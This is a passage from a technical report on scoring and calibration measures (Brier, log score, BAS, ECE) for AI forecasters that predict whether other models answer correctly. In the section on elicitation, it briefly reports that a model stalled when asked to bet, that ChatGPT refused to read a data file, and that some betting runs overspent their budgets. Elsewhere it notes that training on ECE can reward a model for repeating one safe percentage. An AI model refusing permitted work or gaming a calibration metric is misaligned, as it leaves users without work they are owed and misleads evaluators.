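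Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove a related result in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* for training rewards that change smoothly with stated confidence. For such a reward to encourage both correct answers and honest confidence, the amounts for right and wrong answers must come from the same non-negative weighting of thresholds, apart from constants. They credit the general theory of proper scores with two outcomes to Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966), Schervish (1989), and Gneiting and Raftery (2007), and refer to Savage (1971) for its various representations.

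Choosing a proper score therefore means choosing how much each threshold matters. Under the log score, the tickets priced between 99 and 99.9 cents carry as much weight as all those between 50 and 91 cents. Under the Brier score, they carry about 2% as much weight as those between 50 and 91 cents. An analyst who picks the log score gives a lot of weight to decisions that depend on whether something is 99% or 99.9% certain.

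Kelly's rule for sizing bets also connects even-odds bets to the log score. A bettor that follows the rule and gives its prediction probability q stakes a fraction 2q − 1 of its bankroll. A right prediction multiplies the bankroll by 2q, and a wrong one multiplies it by 2(1 − q). The logarithm of that multiplier is ln 2 minus the log score. So if the pilot had offered one bet at a time with no upper limit, and a forecaster had followed Kelly's rule exactly, we could have calculated its log score from the growth of its bankroll. Asking for the probability gets the same information without assuming that the forecaster follows the rule.

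### A score for deciding whether to trust an answer

Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, spread the thresholds differently. Their Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS) is for people who must decide whether to rely on a model's answer. A person with threshold t relies on the answer if the stated confidence s is at least t, gaining 1 if the answer is right and losing t/(1 − t) if it is wrong. Ignoring the answer earns nothing. Wu and colleagues give every threshold from 0 to 1 equal weight, and add up the results for those people who rely on the answer:

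$$U(s,1)=\int_0^s 1\,dt=s,\qquad U(s,0)=-\int_0^s\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt=s+\ln(1-s).$$

BAS is a reward, so higher is better. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is s + (1 − p) ln(1 − s), whose slope is (p − s)/(1 − s). The reward rises until s reaches p and then falls, so BAS is strictly proper. (When p is exactly 1, the reward keeps rising as s approaches 1.)

A bet that pays 1 at threshold t is worth 1/(1 − t) of the one-dollar tickets, so BAS weights thresholds by w(t) = 1/(1 − t). This is close to 1, half the Brier weight, at low thresholds and close to the log weight at high ones. Tan and colleagues call the same formula the Brier-Log Hybrid. Users with more to lose can change the weighting. Wu and colleagues try multiplying it by 2t and by 3t², which gives high thresholds more influence. They also prove that honest reporting remains the best policy under any positive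 weighting.

One of their examples shows the effect of the lopsided weighting. Two models each give one right answer and one wrong answer. The first states 99.9% confidence both times, and the second states 0.1%. Both models have an average Brier score of 0.50 and an average log score of 3.45, but the first has a BAS of −2.45 and the second has a BAS of 0.0005. Almost everyone would act on the first model's wrong answer and ignore both answers from the second, which is unhelpful but harmless in the second model's case.

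The Brier and log scores penalize giving 99% to a wrong answer as much as giving 1% to a right one, and in this sense they treat overconfidence and underconfidence symmetrically, as Wu and colleagues describe. But the log score doesn't penalize equal errors in either direction equally. If the true chance is 90%, stating 95% adds 0.021 to the average penalty and stating 85% adds 0.011, so at high probabilities the log score already penalizes overconfidence more. In Wu and colleagues' tests, BAS and the log score were highly correlated because the models' worst errors were overconfident ones.

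BAS is better suited to a model judging its own answers than to Todasco's forecasters, which predict whether other models are right. An honest forecaster expects a reward of 1 for an answer that is certainly right and 0 for one that is certainly wrong, though both forecasts are perfect. More seriously, BAS gives little weight to low thresholds. If a forecaster gives a right answer a 0.01% chance of being right, the reward is 0.0001, hardly less than the 0.01 it would have earned by saying 1%. Two of the six answering models in the pilot failed most of the time, so confident predictions of failure were common. A test should penalise a mistaken prediction of failure as heavily as an equally confident mistaken prediction of success, and both Brier and log scores do so.

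### Confident mistakes

Brier and log scores differ most when a forecaster is nearly certain and wrong. The table below gives each score for a single forecast of an event that doesn't happen.

| Stated probability | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.9801 | 4.61 |
| 99.99% | 0.9998 | 9.21 |
| 100% | 1 | infinite |

When a forecast turns out wrong, having stated 99.99% instead of 99% raises its Brier score by 2% and doubles its log score. A forecaster who says 99.99% expects to be wrong once in ten thousand times instead of once in a hundred, and the Brier score adds little penalty for that much bolder claim. But the Brier score can never exceed 1, so one terrible forecast among 600 raises the average by at most 0.0017. Under the log score, a single wrong forecast at 100% makes the average infinite, however good the other 599 were.

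One bad forecast is weak evidence of a habit of overstatement. Suppose a forecaster states 99.9% for many events that each have a 99% chance. Its average Brier score is worse than that of an honest forecaster, who states 99%, by (0.009)², or 0.000081. That is less than 1% of the honest forecaster's score of 0.0099. Its average log score is worse by 0.0141, a quarter of the honest forecaster's 0.056. If people will rely on the difference between one error in a hundred and one in a thousand, the Brier average could easily hide a serious problem.

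The log score's advantage in detecting this habit is smaller than those percentages suggest, because chance misses also affect the log score more. If both forecasters predict the same independent events, the honest forecaster's expected lead reaches two standard errors after about 1,070 events under the log score and about 1,960 under Brier. Each pilot run had 600 predictions, few of them near 99% certain, so neither score could reliably separate the two forecasters in a test of that size.

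### Clipping and rounding

The usual remedy for infinite scores is clipping, which replaces any forecast outside certain limits with the nearest limit. Wu and colleagues, for example, treat any confidence above 99.99% as 99.99%. Clipping the log score at both ends removes the cheapest and most expensive tickets. The score remains proper, but a forecaster that believes 99.999% gains nothing by reporting that instead of 99.99%. Tan and colleagues recommend much tighter limits, about 0.5% and 99.5%, because an unbounded penalty in training can lead a model to give up on hard questions.

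The choice of limits can change which forecaster gets the better log score. Suppose two forecasters predict the same 100 events, of which 99 happen. The first always states 100% and the second 95%. With limits of 0.1% and 99.9%, the first has the better average log score, 0.070 against 0.081 (lower is better). With limits of 0.01% and 99.99%, the first scores 0.092 and does worse than the second. The first has the better Brier score, 0.0100 against 0.0115, and its forecasts are closer to the 99% of events that happened. An analyst who chooses the limits after seeing the results could choose the winner, so analysts should fix the limits beforehand and report them with the score.

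Rounding causes a related problem. A prompt may ask for a whole number from 0 to 100, so a forecaster that believes 99.7% can't report it exactly. Tan and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, the best report for the rewards they study is one of the two allowed values on either side of the forecaster's actual belief, here 99% or 100%. Under Brier it is always the closer value, here 100%, while under an unclipped log score it is 99%, because reporting 100% carries a 0.3% risk of an infinite loss.

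When a model writes "100%" and is wrong, it may have meant that it was certain, or it may have rounded. Scoring the forecast as 99.99% assumes it was nearly certain. If the prompt asks for whole percentages, limits of 0.5% and 99.5% fit the rounding better, since 99.5% is the lowest belief that rounds to 100%. Alternatively, the prompt can forbid 0 and 100 or allow decimals. The prompt should also state any limits used in scoring, because the model can respond only to rules it knows about. Kalai and colleagues put the penalty in the question for the same reason.

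### Rare events

Some forecasts concern events that almost never happen, such as a strong model failing an easy question. If the chance is one in a thousand, an honest forecaster has an expected Brier score of 0.000999, and one that always states 0% has an expected score of 0.001. That gap of one millionth is too small to detect in any realistic test. A forecaster that states 1%, ten times the true chance, does about 8% worse than the honest one under Brier and about 85% worse under the log score. If the rare event would be harmful, the differences between 0%, 0.1% and 1% matter, and the log score measures them much better.

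Neither score can make up for a lack of events. In 600 independent forecasts of events with a one in a thousand chance, there is a 55% chance that none happens. A forecaster that always stated 0% then gets a perfect log score and beats one that stated the true probability. If even one event happens, the first forecaster's log score is infinitely bad or, if the analyst clipped the forecasts, depends mainly on the clipping limit. Either way, the result reflects luck or clipping more than the forecaster's calibration. A test of rare events needs either enough questions for many events to happen or a deliberate selection of questions on which they are more common. Results from selected questions may not carry over to ordinary ones.

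### Which score to report

For a follow-up to the pilot, the Brier score is the better main measure. The answering models were right between 22% and 97% of the time, so most sensible forecasts would fall in the range where the two scores largely agree. A run has only a few hundred predictions, and some models will probably forecast 0% or 100% occasionally. Brier penalizes those forecasts heavily when they are wrong, but they can't dominate the overall score, and the analyst doesn't have to choose limits for extreme forecasts.

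The log score is the better main measure when small differences near certainty have practical consequences. For example, someone might use the forecasts to decide which answers can skip human review, and a mistake might cost a hundred or a thousand times as much as a check. The relevant thresholds are then around 99% or 99.9%, and the Brier score gives very little weight to that range. This use requires a large test and forecasts with enough decimal places, since whole percentages can't express the difference between 99.1% and 99.9%. If only one known threshold matters, the analyst can also score that decision directly, as Kalai and colleagues do, although the result will show little about calibration at other thresholds.

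Reporting both scores takes little extra work because they use the same forecasts and outcomes. The analyst should still name the main score before the test, to avoid the temptation to feature whichever gives the more interesting result. If both scores rank the forecasters the same way, the ranking probably doesn't depend much on how the thresholds are weighted. If they disagree, the most likely cause is a few forecasts near 0% or 100%, which the analyst should check individually. A mistaken "100%" could come from a real error of judgement, from rounding, or from a wrong entry in the answer key.

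A plot of each forecaster's average loss on tickets at each price from 0 to 1 can show more than the two averages. If one forecaster's curve is never above the other's, that forecaster does at least as well under every weighting, including Brier, log and BAS. If the curves cross, each forecaster is better at some prices, and the choice between them depends on the decisions the forecasts are for.

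## Separating calibration from the rest of the score

A good Brier score doesn't prove that a forecaster is calibrated. Suppose half of all events happen, and a forecaster says 50% every time. It is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25. A bolder forecaster says 90% for half of the events and 10% for the rest, when the true rates are 80% and 20%. All its forecasts are ten points too extreme, but its expected score is 0.1² + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.17, which is better because lower Brier scores are better. The bolder forecaster gains more from telling likely events from unlikely ones than it loses from the ten-point errors.

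The same thing could easily happen in a follow-up to the pilot. The four strong answering models got 94% of their questions right, and Gemma and Haiku got 30%. A forecaster that knew only the overall rate could say 73% about every answer, which would be calibrated and give a Brier score of 0.198. After some feedback it might say 94% about the strong models and 30% about the weak ones, which is also calibrated and scores 0.106. The score would almost halve with no change in calibration, so testing whether a model has learned to calibrate requires measuring calibration separately from the rest of the score.

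### Murphy's decomposition

The meteorologist Allan Murphy published the standard way to do this in 1973. Put all forecasts with the same stated probability in one group. Group k has $n_k$ forecasts, all stating $q_k$, and a share $o_k$ of its events happened. There are N forecasts in total, and a share $\bar o$ of all the events happened. The average Brier score is then

$$\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_k n_k(q_k-o_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}}\;-\;\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_k n_k(o_k-\bar o)^2}_{\text{resolution}}\;+\;\underbrace{\bar o(1-\bar o)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

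Reliability is the average squared gap between the forecast stated for each group and the group's observed rate. Despite its name, it is a penalty, and it is zero for a calibrated forecaster. Resolution is the spread of the groups' observed rates around the overall rate. It lowers the score, and it is zero for anyone who always gives the same forecast. Uncertainty is the variance of the outcomes, which depends only on the events. It equals the score from always forecasting the overall rate.

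The formula follows from the identity that proved the Brier score proper. Within a group, the average score is $(q_k-o_k)^2+o_k(1-o_k)$. Averaging the first part over the groups gives reliability. The second part is the variance left inside the groups, which equals the total variance minus the variance between groups, or uncertainty minus resolution. For the two forecasters above, this gives:

| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
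|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% or 10% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, calls a forecast useful if its resolution is larger than its reliability term, because it then scores better than always stating the overall rate. A forecaster can fail this test by misjudging just one kind of event. Siegert's simulated example has six equally common kinds of event, with chances from 5% to 55%. The forecaster states the right chance for five of them but says 100% for the 55% kind. The reliability term is 0.034 and the resolution is 0.029, so the forecaster would have scored better by stating the overall rate of 30% every time.

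Real rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, followed a similar pattern. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, compared several methods over 86 days using a decomposition similar to Murphy's. The European weather centre's 52-member ensemble scored 0.266, worse than the 0.244 for always stating the overall rate. A simple reference forecast based on climatology scored 0.234. But the ensemble had higher resolution (0.044 against 0.032). Without miscalibration, the ensemble would have scored 0.200 and the reference forecast 0.212.

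Which one is better depends on whether the user can recalibrate. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert note that statistical correction can always repair reliability in principle but cannot improve resolution. In practice the repair is rarely as good as these figures suggest, because the correction was fitted to and judged on the same days. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* warns that such a calculation overstates what recalibration could achieve.

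Resolution also doesn't depend on whether forecasts point in the right direction. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the extreme case of a forecaster that assigns 0% to everything that happens and 100% to everything that doesn't. Its resolution is the highest possible, because its forecasts separate the events perfectly, but its reliability term is 1. Its Brier score is therefore 1, the worst possible. High resolution means that the forecasts contain information, though a user might have to relabel them to use it.

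*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) shows that every strictly proper score splits in the same way. For the log score, Kullback-Leibler divergences replace the squared differences, and uncertainty becomes the entropy, $-\bar o\ln\bar o-(1-\bar o)\ln(1-\bar o)$. The forecaster that says 90% or 10% has an uncertainty of 0.693, a resolution of 0.193 and a reliability term of 0.044, for a log score of 0.545. Miscalibration cancels 23% of its resolution under the log score and 11% under Brier, as expected from the log score's greater weight on extreme forecasts. *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026) also splits the curve of losses at each ticket price, which shows the thresholds at which miscalibration matters.

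### How much the pilot's stakes explain

The decomposition also gives a way to measure how much information the pilot's stakes contained. The event is now that the forecaster's own yes-or-no prediction was right. Todasco sorts the 5,400 bets into four groups by size:

| Stake (coins) | Bets | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 871 | 644 | 73.9% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 1,710 | 76.0% |
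| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 1,879 | 89.1% |
| 40,000 or more | 170 | 168 | 98.8% |

Suppose an observer sees only a bet's group, and states the share of that group's predictions that were right as the probability that the prediction is right. Since 81.5% of all predictions were right, uncertainty is 0.815 × 0.185 = 0.151. Resolution is the average squared distance of the four groups' shares from 81.5%, weighted by the number of bets, which is 0.0053. The observer's Brier score is 0.145, while someone who ignored the stakes and always said 81.5% would score 0.151. Stake size, grouped this way, therefore accounts for about 3.5% of the variance in whether predictions were right.

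Todasco calls the stakes a "clean, monotonic confidence channel", and accuracy does rise at every step. But the stakes provide little information about most predictions, since the two lowest groups hold more than half of the bets and differ in accuracy by only two points. The largest bets are 98.8% accurate but supply less than a fifth of the resolution. If one picks a right and a wrong prediction at random, the right one is in the higher stake group 62% of the time, counting ties as half.

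The 3.5% sounds worse than it is, because most of the variance in single yes-or-no outcomes is unpredictable even for a well-informed observer. If half of the predictions had a 70% chance of being right and the other half had a 93% chance, someone who knew which were which would explain only 9% of the variance.

The strength of the answering model is a better guide to whether a prediction came true than the size of the stake. The forecasters backed DeepSeek R1 98% of the time and it was right 97% of the time, so at least 95% of their predictions about it must have come true. Together with the published accuracy for the two tiers of answering models, this means that the forecasters were right about 92% of the time on the four strong models and 60% on Gemma and Haiku. An observer who knew only whether a prediction concerned a strong or a weak model would have a resolution of about 0.023, which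 is 15% of the uncertainty and four times the resolution of the stake groups.

Four groups are a coarse summary, so the exact stakes may contain more information. Stakes as a share of the current bankroll might be more informative still, since bankrolls grew more than sixfold on average. The calculation can't show whether the forecasters were calibrated, because it sets each group's forecast equal to that group's own accuracy, which makes the reliability term zero by construction.

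### Reliability diagrams and the faults of ECE

The reliability term averages the squared vertical distances between the points of a calibration curve (also called a reliability diagram) and the diagonal, while the ECE averages the distances themselves. For the forecaster that says 90% or 10%, the reliability term is 0.01 and the ECE is 0.10. The ECE is easier to read because it is in percentage points, but the reliability term gives large gaps more weight. If one forecaster is five points off everywhere and another is 20 points off on a quarter of its forecasts and perfect on the rest, they have the same ECE, but the second has four times the reliability term.

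When miscalibration is very large, the choice of measure hardly matters. Wu and colleagues found ECEs between 49.0% and 84.2% for twelve models on SimpleQA, which are too large to be artifacts of estimation. The choice starts to matter when the ECE is only a few points and someone wants to claim that it fell.

A forecaster can still get a low ECE by always stating the base rate. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that uniformly high confidence can give a deceptively low ECE when accuracy is high. In the pilot, 95% of Gemini's answers were right, so saying 95% every time would have given an ECE of zero.

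Worse, honest forecasting can raise the ECE, so the ECE isn't a proper score. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example in which the true chances are spread evenly between one third and two thirds. If a forecaster always says 50%, all the events fall into one group, and the ECE is the gap between their observed rate and one half. With 150 events, that gap is due only to chance and is about 0.03. An honest forecaster states a different probability each time, so each group contains one event and has an observed rate of 0% or 100%. Each forecast then differs from its group's observed rate by at least one third, which makes the ECE at least one third too.

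Binning makes this much less extreme but doesn't remove it. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) shows that with m bins and n forecasts, an honest forecaster's error is on the order of √(m/n), while the error from always giving the same forecast is on the order of 1/√n. With ten bins, the honest forecaster's error is roughly three times as large. Training a model to lower its ECE can therefore reward it for repeating one safe percentage. The reliability term of the Brier score has the same flaw when used alone, because only the whole score is proper. A report of improved calibration should include the Brier score and the resolution, so that readers can see whether the forecasts merely became more alike.

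### Miscalibration that comes from chance

Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will seem miscalibrated in a small sample. If a bin holds 15 forecasts of 50%, the observed share has a standard error of 13 points. Some bins come out too high and others too low, but squares and absolute values turn every miss into a positive number, so the misses add up instead of cancelling. For a calibrated forecaster, the reliability term comes on average to about

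$$\frac{\text{number of bins}}{N}\times\text{average of }q(1-q).$$

Each pilot forecaster made 150 predictions per round. If its probabilities had been calibrated and spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and the outcomes were independent, chance alone would give a reliability term of about 0.011 with ten bins. That is about as much as a ten-point error on every forecast would add (0.1² = 0.01). The table gives the expected reliability term for a perfectly calibrated forecaster in tests of different sizes.

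| Forecasts | Bins | Reliability term | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 10 | 0.011 | 0.08 |
| 150 | 3 | 0.003 | 0.05 |
| 600 | 10 | 0.003 | 0.04 |
| 5,400 | 10 | 0.0003 | 0.01 |

Turtel and colleagues' trained forecaster reached an ECE of 0.043 on 965 questions. That is not far above the 0.03 that the earlier calculation gives for perfect calibration, although the exact floor depends on how its forecasts were spread.

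Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, tested this by simulation. They used confidence scores resembling those of a real image classifier and drew the outcomes so that the scores were perfectly calibrated. With 200 examples and the usual 15 bins of equal width, the measured ECE was consistently large over a million repetitions. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, which makes it harder to show that a model has become calibrated. Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, report the same problem for Murphy's terms. The usual estimates of reliability are too large and those of uncertainty too small, while those of resolution can err in either direction.

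Bins can also hide real errors. Suppose a forecaster says 81% for events that happen 71% of the time, and 89% for equally many events that happen 99% of the time. A bin from 80% to 90% would show an average forecast of 85% and an observed share of 85%. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) describes both this cancelling of opposite errors and sampling error in the averages. Using more bins reduces the cancelling but leaves fewer forecasts in each. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves that the statistical bias becomes negligible only when the bins are few relative to the number of forecasts.

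The choice of bins can even change what a reliability diagram appears to show. Dimitriadis and colleagues drew diagrams for one of the Niamey rain forecasts with 9, 10 and 11 bins, and the three look drastically different. The ten-bin diagram has a sharp spike at a forecast of about 25%, which could tempt someone to look for a reason why 25% was special.

### Choosing the bins, or letting the data choose

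The easiest remedy is to use fewer bins and to fix them before seeing the outcomes. If a model only states multiples of ten, each stated value can be its own bin, and the analyst can merge bins that hold few forecasts. Roelofs and colleagues found that bins with equal numbers of forecasts give less biased estimates than bins of equal width. They also proposed ECE-sweep, which increases the number of equal-count bins as long as the observed share never falls from one bin to the next. When they used calibration error to choose among three recalibration methods for ten image classifiers, ordinary ECE led to the right choice for three classifiers and ECE-sweep for seven. Language model researchers have begun to use ECE-sweep. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026), for example, uses it for all its calibration measurements.

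Isotonic regression chooses the number of bins and their boundaries from the data, assuming only that higher forecasts shouldn't go with lower observed rates. Suppose 7 of 10 events happened at a forecast of 60%, 5 of 10 at 70%, and 9 of 10 at 80%. The drop from 7 to 5 violates the assumption, so the method pools those two groups into one with 12 of 20, or 60%, and leaves the third at 90%. It repeats this until no drops remain. Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend reliability diagrams drawn this way. They measure miscalibration as the average score of the original forecasts minus the average score after the isotonic correction. This measure is never negative and works for both the Brier and log scores. The correction still fits some of the noise, so a calibrated forecaster will usually get a value above zero.

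Ferro and Fricker instead keep the bins and subtract an estimate of the part due to chance. In the notation used above, with $o_k$ now the observed share in bin k, the correction to the reliability term is

$$\frac1N\sum_k \frac{n_k\,o_k(1-o_k)}{n_k-1}.$$

In Siegert's simulated example, with 250 forecasts per trial, this correction reduced the average error in the reliability term from +0.0032 to −0.0012. Ferro and Fricker prove that no decomposition can be completely unbiased. The corrected term can be negative, which is a sign that the data show no more miscalibration than chance would produce.

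Hartline and colleagues designed a calibration measure that honest forecasting minimises on average. It splits the forecasts into two bins at a boundary, sums the differences between forecast and outcome in each bin, squares the two sums, adds the squares, and divides by the square of the number of forecasts. It then averages the result over all possible boundaries. Because it doesn't divide by the size of each bin, chance contributes the same amount however the forecasts fall into the bins, so a forecaster gains nothing by bunching them. For 150 forecasts spread between 10% and 90% and all ten points too high, the error adds about 0.007 and chance about 0.001. With ten ordinary bins, the error and chance contribute about equally to the reliability term. The measure is less sensitive when forecasts are too high in one part of the range and too low in another, since the errors partly cancel.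 It also measures only calibration, so a forecaster that always states the base rate still does well.

### Testing against a perfectly calibrated forecaster

An analyst can simulate the reliability terms that chance alone would produce, instead of correcting the estimate. The analyst keeps the forecasts as they are and draws an imaginary outcome for each, so that a forecast of 70% comes true with probability 70% and the forecaster is perfectly calibrated by construction. Repeating this several thousand times, and computing the reliability term with the same bins or isotonic fit each time, gives the range to expect without any miscalibration. If the real value is larger than 95% of the simulated ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. Dimitriadis and colleagues use the same idea to draw a band around the diagonal of a reliability diagram.

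With 150 evenly spread forecasts in ten bins, the 95% limit is about 0.021. A forecaster that is overconfident by ten percentage points throughout would exceed it only about half the time, so a null result from one round is weak evidence of good calibration.

Tests that look for one particular kind of error are more sensitive. If every forecast is ten points too high, the average forecast will exceed the share of events that happened by ten points, which is about three standard errors with 150 forecasts. Overconfidence in both directions leaves these averages equal, but it can be detected by comparing the actual Brier score with the score the forecaster should expect if the forecasts are right. Someone who says 90% or 10% should expect a score of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If the true rates are 80% and 20%, the actual score will be about 0.17, a difference of four standard errors with 150 forecasts.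 This is another test that a forecaster could pass by always saying 50%, so it should accompany the Brier score, not replace it.

All these calculations treat outcomes as independent, and Dimitriadis and colleagues warn that their bands do too. That assumption fails in a test like the pilot, where the 150 predictions in a round concern only 25 questions and several answering models can get the same difficult prime wrong. If the surprises on the same question have a correlation of 0.2, the average of 150 outcomes is as uncertain as that of 75 independent ones. More runs on the same questions won't fix this. The simulation should draw the outcomes for each question together, with a realistic correlation, or it will understate the variation due to chance.

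A bootstrap by question deals with the same problem for differences in Brier score. The analyst draws 100 questions at random from the 100 in the test, allowing repeats, and includes all the forecasts about each question every time it is drawn. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the difference between two conditions depends on the particular questions. The bootstrap is less suitable for the reliability term itself, because resampling adds random variation to what the original data already contain, so the term tends to be even larger in the resampled data.

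### Recalibrating on other questions

Another approach is to measure how much a correction improves forecasts that weren't used to fit it. The analyst fits a recalibration map on some of the questions, applies it to the forecasts on the others, and compares their Brier scores before and after. Rotating which questions are held out lets every question be used for both fitting and testing. If the map lowers the score from 0.170 to 0.162, then at least 0.008 of the original score was correctable miscalibration. If the map makes the score worse, there was either little to correct or too little data to fit the correction. A noisy fit no longer makes a calibrated forecaster look bad, because a map fitted to noise doesn't improve the score on new questions.

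The data must be split by question, so that answers to the same question don't appear in both the training and test sets. With few questions, a map with only two parameters, such as Platt scaling, is probably safer than isotonic regression, which needs more data. Isotonic regression can also produce forecasts of exactly 0% or 100%, which need to be clipped before computing the log score.

The map can be quite crude if it is only used to estimate the average absolute gap, the quantity behind the ECE. *V-ECE* (2026) shows that a map fitted on separate data only has to be right about whether each forecast is too high or too low. It can get the size of every error wrong and still give the right average. Getting the direction wrong adds an error proportional to the real gap at that point, so mistakes about nearly calibrated forecasts have almost no effect.

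## Running the test: eliciting probabilities and measuring learning over rounds

In Todasco's proposed follow-up, a forecaster states a probability for each answer, learns which answers were right, and forecasts the next round. The experimenter has to decide what the probability refers to, how to ask for it, what to show the forecaster after each round, and what to compare the forecaster's improvement with.

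### The event and the answer field

It is safer to ask for the probability that "the grader will mark this model's recorded answer correct", with a note in the prompt that blank or unreadable answers count as incorrect, than to ask "Will this model get the question right?" The második wording is ambiguous because the model may give the right answer in a format that the grading program can't read, or may be right on one attempt and wrong on the next. A program can grade arithmetic, but open questions usually need a person or another language model to grade them. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o grade short factual answers, and human checkers agreed with all 200 verdicts they reviewed.

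The forecaster should give a single number from 0 to 100, the percentage chance that the event happens. Asking for a yes or no and then a confidence is riskier, because "no, 10%" could mean a 10% chance that the answer is right or a very weak belief that it is wrong. Cash and colleagues avoided this problem in their football study by asking for the winner of each game and then for a rating of that pick between 50% and 100%. A single number also avoids it and needs fewer instructions.

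An experimenter who wants the forecaster's reasons to inform its forecast should ask for them first. In the pilot, the short rationale came after the prediction and the stake. A language model writes its reply from beginning to end, so the rationale couldn't influence either of them, although a reasoning model may have thought the question through beforehand.

Some forecasts will be missing or unusable. A forecaster may skip a line, stop halfway through a list of 150, or write 0.9, which could mean 90% or just under 1%. Leaving these forecasts out would improve the score of a forecaster that tends to break off on hard questions. One reasonable rule is to ask again once and, if that fails, enter 50%, which scores 0.25 under the Brier score. The experimenter can then report how often this happened in each condition and whether the result changes without those entries.

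Whole runs can fail too. Todasco had planned to use Kimi K2 Thinking as one of his forecasters, but it repeatedly stalled in the betting condition, so he replaced it with Qwen and left Kimi's control runs out of the comparison. In the football study, ChatGPT refused to read the data file in the final week, so its results cover nine weeks instead of ten. Both decisions look reasonable, but a model that fails only when it has to bet isn't missing at random, and its replacement may differ in ways that affect the comparison. The plan should name a reserve model before the first run and say how many failures lead to a replacement. A program should also check the budgets, as Todasco recommends after three of his betting runs overspent.

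### Asking for a percentage, reading tokens, or sampling

The simplest way to get a probability from a model is to ask for one, but models often repeat a few high numbers. On 2,487 medical exam questions, *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* found typical stated confidences ranging from 90 (Llama 3.1 70B) to 100 (GPT-3.5). The models mostly used multiples of five, and their stated confidences stayed above 80 whether their answers were right or wrong.

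Some models also give access to the probabilities of their next token, a word or piece of a word. The experimenter can ask a yes-or-no question and use the probability of "yes" as the forecast. In the medical study, the token probabilities of the chosen answers were also high, but they were more spread out than the stated confidences and exceeded 80% significantly more often when the answer was right. However, many commercial models don't provide these probabilities. A model that reasons at length may also have reached an answer before it writes "yes", which would push the token probability close to 1 even if the reasoning included doubts.

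Repeated sampling needs only the model's text output. The experimenter asks the same yes-or-no question many times, with some randomness in the replies, and uses the share of yes replies as the model's probability. With twenty repeats, that share has a standard error of up to 11 percentage points, and the test requires twenty times as many queries. The method also measures how much the replies vary, so a model that makes the same mistake every time looks certain.

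Fang and colleagues tried versions of all three methods on models judging their own answers. These are averages over four models and three sets of questions:

| Method | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.311 | 0.641 |
| Share of five samples that agree | 0.296 | 0.678 |
| Probability of "yes" when asked whether its answer is right | 0.218 | 0.668 |

Sampling ranked the answers somewhat better than the stated percentages did, but its calibration was almost as bad. The probability of "yes" was better in both ranking and calibration, though its ECE of 0.218 is still poor.

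The follow-up should use the stated percentage as its main measure, because any forecaster can supply it and users would see it. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* calls verbalized confidence the true test of a model's metacognition, its judgement of its own knowledge, because with implicit methods an outside observer infers the uncertainty. There is also some evidence that stated percentages match what models do. Barkan and colleagues asked models for their chance of success at a job and then whether they would accept or decline it. A cut-off on the stated chance predicted nearly all the decisions when it was allowed to vary with the model's earnings so far. The models wrote the percentage and then the decision in one reply, so some of this agreement may come from having just written the number.

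Repeating a few questions is still worthwhile, as a way to measure noise. If a forecaster gives the percentages q₁, …, qₘ to the same question on different tries, and their average is q̄, then

$$\frac1m\sum_i(q_i-y)^2=(\bar q-y)^2+\frac1m\sum_i(q_i-\bar q)^2.$$

The last term is the variance of the percentages, so random variation worsens the average Brier score by exactly that amount. A standard deviation of ten points between tries worsens the score by 0.01, as much as a ten-point error on every forecast. A forecaster that becomes steadier over the rounds will therefore improve its score, even if its average forecast for each question stays the same.

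Another check compares forecasts with each other. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, asked for the probabilities of logically related events in separate queries. The probabilities of an event and its opposite, a and b, should add up to 1. If they don't, a trader could make a sure profit by betting against both forecasts. In a market that pays according to the log score, the largest sure profit is

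$$-2\ln\!\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)}+\sqrt{(1-a)\,b}\right).$$

Paleka and colleagues count a value of 0.01 or more as a failure. Forecasts of 50% and 60% give about 0.01. Forecasts of 50% and 54% give 0.002 and pass. Forecasts of 99% and 5% also add up to 104%, but they give 0.016 and fail because a four-point excess matters more near certainty.

This check needs no outcomes, so the experimenter can use it to compare prompts before the test begins. Forecasters with fewer inconsistencies tended to have better Brier scores. The correlation was 0.85 for one measure of inconsistency on questions from forecasting websites, and 0.49 for another on questions based on news articles. But a forecaster that always gives 50% passes the check perfectly, and when Paleka and colleagues adjusted forecasts to make them consistent, accuracy did not improve.

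### How much the prompt matters

Wu and colleagues benchmarked twelve models with their BAS score, which rewards confidence that helps people decide when to rely on an answer. In the main comparison, each model gave an answer and a confidence in the same reply, a method they call direct elicitation. The ECEs in this comparison ranged from 49% to 84% on SimpleQA, from 2.6% to 14.2% on multiple-choice medical questions, and from 5.9% to 84.7% on competition mathematics. A model's calibration on one kind of question is evidently a poor guide to its calibration on another.

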